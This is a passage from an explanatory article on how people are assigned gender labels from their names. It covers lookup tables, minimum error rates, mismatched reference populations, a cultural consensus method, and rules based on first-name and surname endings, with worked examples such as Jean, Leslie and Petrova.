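# Gender bias in classifying people by name

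## What it means to classify people by name

Name-based classification means assigning a person a gender label, nearly always "man" or "woman", based on their name and without asking them. Researchers, statistical offices and companies do this, often for millions of people at once, because they have long lists of names and no record of gender. Their methods range from lists of first names to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. All of these methods depend on most societies' tendency to give girls and boys different names. The custom is strong, but parents give some names to both, and a women's name in one country can be a men's name in another.

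The UK Intellectual Property Office does not ask inventors for their sex, so it estimates the share of women among them from their names. The technical annex to its *Female participation in inventorship* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical inventor whose only given name is Jean. The office's software removes the surname, puts "jean" in lower case and pairs it with the country in the inventor's correspondence address. It then searches a table that gives, for each first name, the share of recorded bearers who are women or men. In the British records, 52.3% of people named Jean are female. That is below both the 95% the office wants for a confident match and the 80% it will accept next, so the software searches a second list, which has one label per name and country and no percentages. That list labels Jean as female in Britain, so the office counts the inventor as a woman. If the address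 were French, the software would label the inventor male on the first search, because the French records contain only men named Jean, and if it were Japanese, the software would assign no label.

The office then uses these labels to estimate that women made up between 7.8% and 10.9% of the inventors on applications published in 2024. The lower figure uses only the 95% matches, while the higher one uses every match, including those for British inventors called Jean. The estimate doesn't show the narrow 52.3% behind that label, and the office's own table gives matches of this type an indicative confidence of 70%. Because the office has inventors' postal addresses but not their nationalities, it would also count a Frenchman called Jean who files from Leeds as a woman.

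### Four things a label might record

The word "female" beside Jean's name could refer to any of four things. It could be Jean's self-identified gender, which is Jean's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. It could be the sex in an official record such as a birth certificate. It could be perceived gender, which is what other people take Jean to be from what they see, hear or read. Or it could be the gender conventionally associated with the name in a given place and period, which is a fact about the other people who have the name.

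For many people, gender identity, the sex on their birth certificate, and the genders others infer from their name and appearance all agree. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) describe a woman named Alex, whom people might take for a man from her name and for a woman from her appearance. If Alex were instead non-binary (an umbrella term for people who do not identify as simply a man or a woman) and had "female" on a birth certificate, all four would differ.

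| What the label might record | The answer for Alex |
|---|---|
| Self-identified gender | Non-binary |
| Sex in official records | Female |
| Perceived gender | A woman, to colleagues who meet Alex; a man, to a recruiter who has only the name |
| Gender the name conventionally signals | Nothing definite |

The last row follows *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), which notes that Alex has no unique gendered association in the United States and Canada. A list of names gives direct evidence only for this row. Using the list to fill in any other row requires an extra assumption: that people looking at Alex judge Alex's gender by the name, that Alex's parents followed naming custom for a child of the recorded sex, or that Alex's own sense of gender matches the custom.

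Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) argue in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* that tools for inferring gender from names measure a cultural consensus about how each name is gendered, and that a name's letters have no inherent link to its owner's gender. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore build their tool on the same idea in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*. They describe a name as "gendered female", a phrase they admit is somewhat strange.

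*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) objects that procedures which researchers describe as inferring gender actually return the male/female division of sex. The UK patent office has replaced "gender" with "sex" in its reports on inventors, in line with a review that the British government published in 2025, but the evidence is still a name. The lists used to classify names can also mix official sex with forms of address. *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary* (2021), the World Intellectual Property Organization's account of the dictionary that the British office uses, recommends social security agencies and population registers, which record official sex, as the best sources. It also suggests lists of meeting participants with "Mr." or "Ms." before their names.

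Which of the four meanings matters depends on the research question. According to Dong and Wang, a study of discrimination at the résumé stage should use the gender a recruiter perceives from the name, so a name is close to the right evidence. A study of the interview stage should use the gender the interviewer sees. A study of the pay gap between women and men should use self-identified gender, for which a name is much less direct evidence. A single study can need two meanings. Gautam and colleagues describe an analysis that used names to find out both who writes language-technology papers (a matter of identity) and who gets cited (a matter of perception), although a person's identity and perceived gender need not match.

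### The kinds of rule

A lookup table like the one used for Jean is the simplest tool to describe. An ending rule assigns gender from the last letters of a name, as in "-a means woman". *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) uses a more elaborate version, a program trained on 6 million pairs of forename and gender from Wikidata, a public database, to predict gender from a forename's last eight letters.

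Other rules use words around the name, such as the title "Ms." or family words like "wife" and "son", which can supply a gender label when the name doesn't. However, a rule that labels everyone with a wife as a man relies on the assumption that only men have wives, as well as on the meaning of the English word.

Trained language models can also classify names when prompted, using associations between names and gender learned from huge amounts of text. *Science under Threat?* (2026), an economics study, gave GPT-OSS each author's name and five permitted answers: male, mostly male, mostly female, female, and impossible to know. It then merged the first four into male and female and treated "impossible to know" as missing data. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applied GPT-4o mini to samples of 1,000 Japanese book authors a year. Models can also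 classify people from a whole passage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) used one to label the gender of a story's central character from names, titles and pronouns together.

### Who classifies people by name, and why

People are usually classified by name because nobody collected their demographic data. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office, WIPO thinks asking inventors directly would be the simplest and most accurate method, but that it takes resources, runs into privacy rules and cannot cover old applications. Dong and Wang write that United States law often stops lenders and some federal agencies from collecting demographic data. In *Telling the gender from a name*, Mihaljević and Santamaría say they would ideally use self-identification that people volunteer, but consider this seldom possible.

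Name-based classification is widely used to study scientific authorship, since publication records normally include authors' names but no other information about them. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), a typical recent example, covers 17,772 named authorships of impact case studies, which are accounts of what a piece of research achieved outside the university. The researchers checked the names against two lists in a fixed order and assigned a gender label to 16,446 authorships. The other 1,326 remained unknown, including those of people listed only by their initials. The researchers say the labels should be treated as name-based classifications, not as observations of anyone's gender identity.

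Media counts work in a similar way but first have to find the people. *The Gender Gap Tracker* (Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues, 2021) describes software that downloads the daily output of seven English-language Canadian news sites, picks out everyone the articles quote, and looks up their names. It searches for some people by first name alone, but for public figures it can use first and last name together, which finds the gender by which that particular person is publicly known. Women made up 29% of the people quoted between October 2018 and September 2020. Informed Perspectives' *Gender Gap Tracker* page still publishes weekly figures and now also covers French-language outlets.

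The official British count of inventors uses names to classify them, with 413,014 people in the data. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used first names to fill in a respondent's sex when they left the question blank or ticked both boxes. Someone who ticked both on purpose could therefore be recorded as only male or only female based on their name.

Marketing differs from all of these uses because the label affects the messages a person receives. RetentionX, a company that analyses customer data for online shops, predicts each customer's gender from first name and country. In a January 2026 review on the app store of Shopify, which hosts online shops, a customer praised a similar product as an easy way to tag shoppers by gender for email campaigns. The email company Unosend publishes sample code that uses such labels. One sample greets a contact labelled "female" with "Dear Ms." and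 her surname, and everyone else with "Hi" and a first name. Another sends men to the men's collection and women to the latest women's arrivals, with neutral wording for contacts whose gender is unknown. The person can therefore see a mistake in the emails they receive, whereas an inventor wouldn't see one in a national count. *What's in a Name?*, a post about the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, also lists diversity programmes and political campaigns as users of gender classification by name.

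### Errors, and when they amount to bias

The reference label is the gender that a tester takes as correct. A person is misclassified if the system's label differs from the reference label or from the person's own report, and unclassified if the system gives no label, either because it does not recognize the name or because its confidence is too low. For 9,600 of the stories in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, the researchers had fixed the character's gender in advance, which provided the reference label. The model's label matched it in 90.5% of cases. The model misclassified 5.5% of the characters and left 4.0% unclassified.

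Reference labels for real people are themselves open to doubt. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, tested five tools on 7,076 names that earlier researchers had labelled by hand, mostly from titles, pronouns, photographs and biographies on the web. For one batch of 1,952 medical authors, the labellers looked at the forename first and searched further only if it left them unsure. A tool that reads forenames ought to match such labels easily, so a match is weak evidence that the tool has identified the author's own gender correctly. Lockhart and colleagues instead asked 19,924 scholars about themselves. Gautam and colleagues regard asking people as the only way to get a true reference label for identity.

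Most systems also have a threshold, the minimum confidence required to accept a label. A higher threshold generally means that fewer people are misclassified and more are left unclassified. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) used a list of names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time, and removed every paper whose first author had any other name. The list leaves out names such as Sam and Pat. At its 95% level, the UK patent office can label 48.7% of its inventors. Accepting weaker matches reduces the unclassified share to 8.9%, but also produces less reliable labels, like Jean's.

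A two-label system misclassifies every non-binary person it labels, and can avoid the error only by leaving them unlabelled. Neither a different threshold nor more data can make either label correct. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) acknowledges that the name tools behind its data on computer scientists could not have labelled any non-binary academic correctly. A third label is only a partial remedy. The Gender Gap Tracker has a category called "other", but it combines people who identify as non-binary with people whose names both women and men have, and a first name alone cannot separate the two groups. Tests can also miss the problem. When Van Buskirk and colleagues checked their tool against a survey of US academics, they left out the respondents, fewer than 1%, who had chosen "other identity" or preferred not to say.

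The argument applies when someone reads a label as a person's self-identified gender. Most people called Mary are women, so a label that means only that would not be wrong for a non-binary person called Mary.

A rule for classifying people by name is biased when it is wrong more often for some groups than for others, however good its overall score. One batch in Santamaría and Mihaljević's test data consists of 400 mathematicians: 291 men, 58 women and 51 people whose gender the labellers could not settle. Leaving out those 51, a coin toss would be wrong about half the time for women and men alike, so it would be inaccurate but not biased. Calling everyone a man would be right for 83% of the remaining people but wrong for every woman. Real tools are far more accurate than either rule, but their overall scores can hide the same kind of gap. Lockhart and colleagues found that the most popular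 tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of their scholars, and 3.5 times as often for women as for men.

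## Lookup tables and the probability that a name belongs to a woman

To build a lookup table, a researcher or company takes records that give both a first name and a sex, and divides the number of women with each name by the total number of people with that name. If the records contain 770 women and 230 men called Leslie, the entry for Leslie is 770/1,000, or 77%. Lockhart and colleagues use this percentage to explain the method: if 77% of the Leslies in the reference population (the people whose records went into the table) are women, then each new Leslie is 77% likely to be a woman.

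Most users want a label rather than a probability, so the software usually picks the gender with the larger share. If 770 of 1,000 people named Leslie are women, it labels every Leslie a woman, which is right for all 770 women and wrong for all 230 others.

Someone who needs only the total number of women in a group can add up the share of women for each person's name instead of labelling each person. A hundred people named Leslie then count as 77 women, whereas they would all be counted as women if each were labelled by name. Lockhart and colleagues recommend this method for estimates about whole groups. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* also keeps the share, but uses it to describe the name rather than the person.

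### The minimum error

The 23% in this example is the lowest expected error rate for Leslie under any rule that uses only the name. Statisticians call it the Bayes error rate. More sophisticated software can't lower it, because two people with the same name give it identical input. The software can only label all Leslies alike or divide them at random. If it labels them all women, it is wrong for 23% of them, and if it labels them all men, it is wrong for 77%. Dividing them at random gives an expected error rate between the two. For example, if the software labels a random 77% of Leslies as women, to match the true proportion, it can be expected to misclassify 23% of the women and 77% of the others, which is about 35% of all Leslies.

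If a share *p* of a name's bearers are women, the minimum error for that name is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The minimum error for a list of people is the average of the minimum errors for their names. For a list of Marys and Johns, it is close to zero.

More information about each person can lower the minimum error, because it divides people with the same name into smaller groups, each with its own share of women. Lockhart and colleagues point out that the proportion of women among Leslies in Utah in 2015 differs from the proportion among Leslies overall, though a rule would still misclassify some of them. The reduction in error can vary widely between groups. In the UK patent office's table, the minimum error for Jean falls to zero for people with a French address but is 47.7% for those with a British address.

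The probability that a name belongs to a woman depends on whose records went into the table. Van Buskirk and colleagues, who pooled records from more than 150 countries, put it at 42% for Leslie. The name-checking service Genderize gives a 70% probability that someone called Kim is female, based on 83,361 records worldwide. Agify's *Name-to-Gender Classification* shows that restricting the search to Denmark changes the result to a 96% probability that Kim is male, based on 3,626 records.

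### When the reference and target populations differ

A lookup table gives the right probabilities only if the women's share of each name is about the same in the reference population as in the target population, meaning the people a user wants to classify. Lockhart and colleagues write that the two populations are almost never the same, and give the American Sociological Association as an example. Women make up 56% of its members, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. Lockhart and colleagues expect even a table built from the association's own members to undercount women in the sex and gender section and overcount them in mathematical sociology.

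Suppose that 77% of the association's Leslies are women. The odds that a Leslie is a woman are then 77 to 23, compared with 56 to 44 for members in general, so having the name multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If women in each section have the same mix of names as women elsewhere in the association, and the same is true of men, this multiplier is the same in every section and only the starting odds differ.

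| Group | Women in the group | Women among its Leslies | Wrong if every Leslie is labelled a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole association | 56% | 77% | 23% |
| Sex and gender section | 83% | 93% | 7% |
| Mathematical sociology section | 33% | 56% | 44% |

The table would give 77% in all three groups. The problem is much smaller for strongly gendered names. If 99% of the people with a name in the association are women, about 97% of those with that name in mathematical sociology are too. For a more evenly shared name, the label can be wrong for the majority. If 60% of the people with a name in the association are women, only 37% of those in mathematical sociology would be, but the software would still label them all women.

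The populations can differ in other ways too. Lockhart and colleagues note that scientific authors often give only initials, that people use nicknames in informal settings, and that online trolls may invent names. The gender categories may also differ, since US federal birth records list no babies as non-binary.

One remedy is to build the table from data on the population it will be used to classify. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, and built their table from names and genders that the portal's users had reported. About 41% of the CVs they analysed came with a self-reported gender. The table supplied a label for another 36%, and about 23% remained unknown. Such a table matches the portal's users far more closely than one built from American baby names would, although users who state their gender may still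 differ from those who don't.

### What the main sources leave out

Many researchers start with American baby names, which are available for free. According to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, the data come from applications for Social Security cards and cover births in the United States after 1879. They leave out everyone born abroad and many people born before 1937 who never applied for a card. The agency does not edit the entries, so the recorded sex is sometimes wrong, and "Unknown" and "Baby" appear as names. It also withholds very rare names to protect privacy.

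Using only the Social Security Administration's yearly lists of the 1,000 most popular names for each sex leaves out more people, and girls more often than boys. According to the agency's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, these lists cover 75.6% of boys and 67.3% of girls born in 2025.

West, Jacquet and colleagues (2012), in *The role of gender in scholarly authorship*, used the top-1,000 lists for births from 1880 to 2010 to classify authors in JSTOR, a digital archive of academic papers. They labelled a name only if at least 95% of its recorded bearers had the same sex, which excluded Leslie and left 6,879 names. They could label 73.3% of the 2.8 million authorships that had full first names (an authorship is one person's credit on one paper). Another 24.3% had names that weren't on the lists, about ten times the 2.4% with names that both sexes used. West and colleagues warn that their data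 may underrepresent authors of some nationalities, and that the American lists would misclassify an Italian man called Andrea as a woman.

Web profiles cover more of the world. Genderize's *Check the gender of a name* describes a dataset of about 1 billion people, but coverage is uneven. Agify's *Our Data* lists 109 million records for the United States, 7.1 million for the Netherlands and only 4.7 million for China. It describes the data as collected "from all over the web", so users can't tell much about who is missing or how anyone's gender was recorded. Lockhart and colleagues call the collection a proprietary black box. According to Genderize, a probability of 0.92 for female means that 92% of the people with that name in its data are female, and the prediction will be right at the same rate "on an unbiased sample", though a customer list or a set of conference speakers is rarely unbiased.

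Other tables combine official lists from several countries. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gender by Name* (2020) adds up counts of babies from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, then calculates a single probability for each of 147,270 names. The American counts run from 1880 to 2019 and those for England and Wales only from 2011 to 2018, so American usage will decide the result for most names that both countries share. The World Gender Name Dictionary, which the UK patent office uses, keeps each country's records separate. According to WIPO's *Using the World Gender Name Dictionary* (2023), version 2.0 has more than 26 million records linking names to 195 countries and territories. The user then has to know which country to look in, and a postal address doesn't always show this.

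### The cultural consensus method

In a 2022 preprint, Van Buskirk and colleagues presented a free, open alternative to the commercial services, built from 36 public sources with more than 500,000 different names. About twenty of the sources are sets of official name statistics from Europe, Turkey, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The others include Wikidata, a database of Olympic athletes, a list generated from Facebook and the output of earlier classification tools. For most of Africa, Asia and South America, the method has to rely largely on these less systematic collections.

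The 36 sources sometimes disagree, and there is no answer key to check them against. The researchers therefore used cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed to infer a community's shared beliefs from the answers of individual informants. Here the sources are the informants, and the question for each name is whether it is female or male. The method jointly estimates the consensus on each name and the "competence" of each source, which is the probability that the source gives the consensus answer.

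The calculation goes as follows:

1. Give every source a competence of 0.9.
2. For each name, calculate how well the sources' answers fit a female consensus. Call this *F*. It is the product of one number per source: the source's competence if it lists the name as female, and 1 minus its competence if it lists the name as male. Calculate *M*, the fit with a male consensus, the other way round. The probability that the consensus is female is *F* / (*F* + *M*).
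3. Recalculate each source's competence as its average agreement with these probabilities across all the names.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose source A lists a name as female while B and C list it as male. In the first round, *F* is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 and *M* is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so the probability of a female consensus is 10%. Now suppose, judging by all the other names, A has a competence of 0.95 and B and C only 0.7 each. *F* becomes 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 and *M* becomes 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The probability rises to 78% because A is now reliable enough to outweigh B and C together.

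Competence here measures how well a source agrees with the others, which can differ from how accurate it is. An error-free Italian register would score lower for listing Andrea as male if most of the other sources listed it as female. The formula also treats the sources as independent, so an error carried over from one tool to another counts as a second piece of evidence.

The final probability measures confidence about which gender the consensus favours, not the share of bearers who are women. For example, if 58% of the Leslies in each of three sources are women, all three sources list the name as female. If each source has a competence of 0.9, the method then gives a 99.9% probability of a female consensus, although 42% of the Leslies are not women. The researchers' software also supplies a plain average across the sources, which is a better guide to how often a label will be wrong.

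### How well it did

Van Buskirk and colleagues tested the method on 5,778 academic authors from the collection by Santamaría and Mihaljević, 10,464 researchers in language technology, and 7,188 US academics who had stated their gender in a survey. The method's labels matched the reference labels about 96% of the time, and it left between 1.1% and 3.0% of people unclassified. The results depended heavily on the kind of name. Van Buskirk and colleagues counted a name as strongly gendered if at least 90% of its recorded bearers had the same gender.

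| Kind of name | Labels that matched |
|---|---|
| Strongly gendered, with at least ten records (Anita, Jose, Fatima) | About 99% |
| Strongly gendered, with fewer than ten records | About 93% |
| Strongly gendered only within a country or decade (Andrea, Toru, Alexis) | 78% to 85% |
| Weakly gendered even then (Akira, Leslie, Kim) | About 70% |

Between 76% and 88% of the people in each group had names of the first kind, which explains most of the high overall score.

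The elaborate part of the method made very little difference to the labels. A simple average that treated all 36 sources as equally reliable gave the same label for more than 99% of people. It did no worse on two of the groups, and on the language-technology researchers it matched 20 fewer people out of more than 10,000. Having many sources did help. American baby names alone labelled only 82.1% of the authors in the Santamaría and Mihaljević collection, with 93.1% of those labels correct, while the simple average labelled 96.8% and got 95.5% right.

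Researchers still use the software. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) ran it on every recorded version of each author's first name and chose one label by majority vote.

### Whether more data or context would help

Van Buskirk and colleagues conclude that name-based classification is already close to its limit, and that more data on names, or context such as a person's country, is unlikely to improve it meaningfully. Lockhart and colleagues agree that the best tools are approaching the limit. The strongest evidence comes from a comparison in which Van Buskirk and colleagues sorted people into five bands by how strongly gendered their names were. With the name Jean excluded, neither their method nor any of four commercial services did much better or worse in any band than expected from the recorded shares of women and men with those names. This would be the result if the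 tools were making about as few errors as possible.

The evidence about context is weaker. To find out whether knowing the country would help, the researchers took the people whose names are strongly gendered only within a country and used the program Ethnea to guess each person's ethnicity from their first name and surname. They converted the guess into a country or set of countries and classified the person again using only records from there. The results did not change significantly for two groups and got worse for the third. But a guessed ethnicity is a poor substitute for a known country. An American woman called Andrea with an Italian surname, for example, might well be matched to Italian records and classified as a man. The guesses also changed only 12% of the labels, so the test provides little evidence of how much a recorded birthplace or nationality would help. Judging by the country-specific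 figures, it could help a great deal for people called Jean or Kim.

Even so, perfect context would barely raise the overall score in these groups, because few people in them have such names. They make up 9.1% of the Santamaría and Mihaljević authors, and the method already labels 85% of them correctly. Getting the rest right would add about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.1 in the survey of US academics. The claim therefore holds for the average error among academics like these, but context may still help a person called Andrea, or a population with many more such names.

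The claim about more data also needs qualifying, because real records of the names missing from all 36 sources might still help. The researchers tried NamSor, a commercial service, on those names, and it did about as well as labelling everyone a man. That shows only that a commercial guess adds little, and the paper recommends collecting more records to improve coverage. In these three groups the benefit would again be small, since so few people were unclassified.

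The limit could be much lower elsewhere. Among authors in Santamaría and Mihaljević's dataset whom Ethnea classed as Chinese, 47% had names that were either missing from the sources or weakly gendered, compared with 5% of those it classed as English. Writing a Chinese name in Latin letters removes much of its information about gender, and adding more records in Latin letters won't restore it.

*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, whose team included one of the method's designers, compared the method's labels with the genders US computer scientists had reported in a survey. The labels were wrong disproportionately often for East Asian names, so the team accepted them only if the software's confidence was above 85%, compared with 75% for other names. For people whose labels did not meet the threshold, the team used the gender that student assistants had perceived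 from photographs on faculty websites. The combined procedure matched the survey answers of 794 of the 811 scientists, or 98%.

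## Rules based on how a name ends

A rule based on a name's ending can label names that are missing from a lookup table, because it needs only the last few letters. People make similar guesses. In an experiment by Cassidy, Kelly and Sharoni (1999), which Slepian and Galinsky (2016) describe, participants completed a sentence that began "After Corla went to bed". They were far more likely to write "she" next than participants who saw the name Colark, who tended to write "he". The researchers had invented both names, so the participants could only go by the sound.

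### Why endings carry information

Cassidy and colleagues found that women's names in English have more syllables on average than men's, are stressed on the first syllable less often, and usually end in a vowel (summarised in Ackermann and Zimmer, 2021, *The sound of gender*).

Part of the explanation is how Europeans have made new names. For centuries German speakers have formed women's names by adding *-a* or *-e* to men's names, as in Martina from Martin and Christiane from Christian, but German has no ending that turns a woman's name into a man's. Ackermann and Zimmer trace this habit to Latin and find it only in European languages. Slepian and Galinsky treat a Latin origin as possible but unproven for English.

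In Italian the pattern is stronger, because names follow the grammar of nouns, which mostly end in *-o* if masculine and *-a* if feminine. Luca, a man's name, is an exception. Other languages mark gender in ways that an ending rule misses. Turkish parents can choose a name for its meaning, such as Gül ("rose") for a girl or Yılmaz ("fearless") for a boy. Germans have to know that Doris is a woman's name and Boris a man's, since both end in *-oris*.

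To see how far the sound patterns extend, Ackermann and Zimmer took the 30 most popular names for newborn girls and the 30 most popular for newborn boys in each of 13 countries. They scored each name's final sound for sonority, which is roughly how open and resonant a sound is. An *a* gets 10 points, and a *p*, *t* or *k* gets 1. These are the median scores in eight of the countries:

| Country | Girls' names | Boys' names |
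|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10 | 4 |
| Hungary | 10 | 4.5 |
| Germany | 10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 8 | 4 |
| Israel | 9 | 5 |
| France | 9 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.5 | 9 |
| China | 5 | 5 |

The final sound distinguishes girls' names from boys' names well in Poland and hardly at all in Japan or China. A statistical model that used the final sound and two other features of each name's sound classified 71% of the names from these eight countries correctly. A similar model that also counted syllables was right for 81% of names from eight European countries where most people speak related languages. Guessing would be right half the time. Both scores are somewhat inflated because Ackermann and Zimmer tested each model on the same names they had fitted it to.

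The only pattern that held in every country they compared was that boys' names had slightly more vowels like *a*, *o* and *u* before the final sound (0.2 to 0.6 more per name). In much of Europe, therefore, an *a* in the middle of a name is weak evidence for a boy, while an *a* at the end is strong evidence for a girl. Sounds in the rest of the name can still help where the ending doesn't. Ngai (2023) trained a program on the sounds in 212 common Mandarin names, and it classified about 80% of its test names correctly.

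### A one-letter classifier worked by hand

Many programmers first meet an ending rule in the textbook for NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit, a free collection of software for analysing text. The first exercise in its chapter *Learning to Classify Text* is to classify first names by gender. The chapter explains that names ending in *a*, *e* and *i* are likely to be female, and names ending in *k*, *o*, *r*, *s* and *t* are likely to be male. The exercise builds a program that reads only a name's last letter and uses a list of women's names and a list of men's names to learn how much each letter should count. The lists, which date from the early 1990s, contain 5,001 women's names and 2,943 men's, according to a class transcript from the University of Pittsburgh.

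The program is a naive Bayes classifier. It starts with the odds that a name is a woman's before reading any letters, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of women's names with a given ending divided by the share of men's names with it. For any name ending in *a*, the calculation is:

1. The starting odds are 5,001 to 2,943, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of a woman.
2. The book's likelihood ratio for a final *a* is 33.2 to 1.
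3. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 56 to 1.
4. As a probability, that is 56/57, or about 98%.

The program therefore gives Joshua and Luca a 98% probability of being women, the same as Maria. It would do this even if both names were on the men's list, because it keeps only how often each letter comes last in the lists. The ratio changes a little between runs because each run sets aside a different random 500 names for testing. The Pittsburgh class got 37.2 to 1, which also gives 98%.

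Most letters are much weaker evidence than *a*. In the Pittsburgh run, a final *n* was 2.1 times as common among men's names as among women's. Dividing 2.1 by the starting odds of 1.7 to 1 for a woman gives about 1.2 to 1 for a man, or 55%, so the program labels Kathryn a man, one of the errors the book lists. If she spelled her name Katherine, the final *e* would lead the program to give a 74% chance that she is a woman.

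Teachers still use the exercise. Taboada includes it in a course on language and computers, but warns that the task is very simplistic and treats gender as binary.

### Counting names and counting people

The NLTK classifier was right on 77% of its 500 test names. Calling every name a woman's would have been right about 63% of the time, because the lists contain more women's names, so the last letter adds about 14 percentage points. With so few test names, the score could easily be off by three or four points either way. The Pittsburgh class scored 81.6% after adding the first letter, but the difference is too small to show that the first letter helps. In the textbook, adding the first letter and a count of every letter in the name left accuracy at about 77%.

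Some of the errors are unavoidable. According to the Pittsburgh transcript, 365 names, including Alex, Ashley and Tracy, are on both the women's list and the men's. A rule that gives each name a single label must get one of its two entries wrong, which means errors on 4.6% of all entries in the collection.

The lists also supply the reference labels, so any mistakes in them affect the test results. For example, Taylor is only on the men's list, so a rule that labels Taylor a man because of the final *r* is scored as correct, although many women are called Taylor.

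More importantly, 77% is a share of names, and most users want to classify people. Each list includes a name once, whether a million people have it or ten, so accuracy over names can be higher or lower than accuracy over people. Suppose a rule is right about nine names out of ten and wrong only about Joshua. Its accuracy over names is 90%, but its accuracy over people is 70% in a group of 100 that includes 30 Joshuas and 100% in a group with no Joshuas.

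The 98% for a final *a* has the same weakness. To apply it to people, a user would have to replace both of the numbers behind it. The starting odds should come from the share of women in the group, and the likelihood ratio should compare the shares of women and men with that ending, not the shares of names. If 35% of the women in a profession and 3% of the men have names ending in *a*, the ratio is about 12 to 1. When half the profession are women, someone whose name ends in *a* is 92% likely to be a woman. When only a fifth are women, the probability falls to 74%, and about a quarter of the people the rule labels as women are men.

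### Surnames and patronymics

In some languages the last name changes with gender too. Most Icelanders have a patronymic, a last name made from their father's first name, so Jón's daughter is Jónsdóttir and his son is Jónsson. A Russian brother and sister may have the last names Petrov and Petrova, and a Polish couple Kowalski and Kowalska. Because these endings are part of the grammar, they are usually better evidence of gender than the last letter of a first name.

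Surname rules are also useful where first names are missing. The Web of Science, a large database of research papers, has recorded authors' full first names only since 2008. An earlier paper's author might be listed as "I. Petrova", which a surname rule can classify but a lookup table of first names can't.

Lewison and Markusova (2011), in *Female researchers in Russia*, used such a rule on papers from 1985, 1995 and 2005, starting with the 61,787 that had only Russian addresses. They marked every surname ending in *a* as a woman's and the rest as men's, apart from surnames with endings that a historian had advised them to leave unlabelled, such as *-dze* and *-o*. Shevchenko, for example, is the same for women and men. The rule for *a* had no exceptions, so it would have labelled the composer Mikhail Glinka a woman.

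Paul-Hus, Bouvier and colleagues (2015), in *Forty years of gender disparities in Russian science*, required longer endings. They counted *-ova*, *-eva*, *-ina*, *-aia* and *-aya* as women's endings, and *-ov*, *-ev*, *-in*, *-ky* and several others as men's. They made an exception for *-tsoi* and *-tsoy*, because Tsoi is a surname of Korean origin used by both women and men. This rule would leave Glinka unlabelled. It labelled at least one author on 89% of about 1.06 million papers. The share of authors labelled must be lower, because a paper with five authors counts even if only one of them has a label.

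Larivière and colleagues (2013) applied the method beyond Russia in a worldwide study of who publishes research. Besides matching first names to lists, they used the surname endings *-ov*, *-ev* and *-in* to identify men and *-ova*, *-eva* and *-ina* to identify women in eight countries: Russia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Uzbekistan. Luxembourg is a surprising choice because surnames there don't normally change with gender. The rule classifies a woman from Luxembourg with the surname Martin as a man because her surname ends in *-in*.

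Boekhout, van der Weijden and Waltman (2021), in *Gender differences in scientific careers*, reused the rule for the same eight countries, but only when three classification tools had failed to label an author as a man or a woman from the first name. This limits the errors the rule can cause, since a woman called Marie Martin would get her label from "Marie". They also checked the labels that Larivière and colleagues had assigned to a sample of authors, and found that 12.3% of the "woman" labels and 1.8% of the "man" labels were wrong. Those figures cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how often the surname step fails.

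### When a family moves or a spelling changes

A surname indicates gender only as long as families and officials adjust it to match each person's gender. If Mr Petrov and Ms Petrova move to a country where children take one parent's surname unchanged, their daughter may be registered as Petrov and their son as Petrova. A surname rule would then misclassify both. An Icelandic family abroad may likewise keep Jónsson as a fixed surname and pass it to daughters.

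Foreign co-authors cause the opposite problem, because they add surnames that don't change with gender to a set of Russian papers. Before 2008 the Web of Science didn't link each author to an address, so Paul-Hus and colleagues could not always tell who was Russian. Their rule would label a Spanish man called Medina or Villanueva a woman, and a Chinese woman called Lin a man. They expected such cases to be infrequent, reasoning that few Russian papers had foreign co-authors. That assumption is fair for the Soviet period but weaker for later years, since the share of papers with a foreign address rose from 6% in 1985 to 38% in 2005 in Lewison and Markusova's data.

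Lewison and Markusova were more cautious. They left a surname ending in *a* unlabelled if it appeared only on papers with foreign co-authors, since it might come from a country where the ending has nothing to do with gender. This reduced coverage, and the unlabelled share of authorship grew from 20% in 1985 to 31% in 2005.

A surname rule restricted to certain countries has the same problem as a country-by-country lookup table, because an author's address may not match their country of origin. Boekhout and colleagues inferred each author's country of origin from the addresses on the author's papers, so they would count a French woman who has published only from Prague as Czech.

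Romanisation, the writing of a name from another script in Latin letters, also complicates these rules. Paul-Hus and colleagues had to list *-ky*, *-kii* and *-kiy* because English-language records spell the same Russian ending in all three ways. Their list still has no match for Petroff, an older French spelling of Petrov, or for Petrowa, the German spelling of Petrova. The rule would leave people with these names unlabelled, although both names are clearly gendered in Russian.

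### Models that learn longer endings

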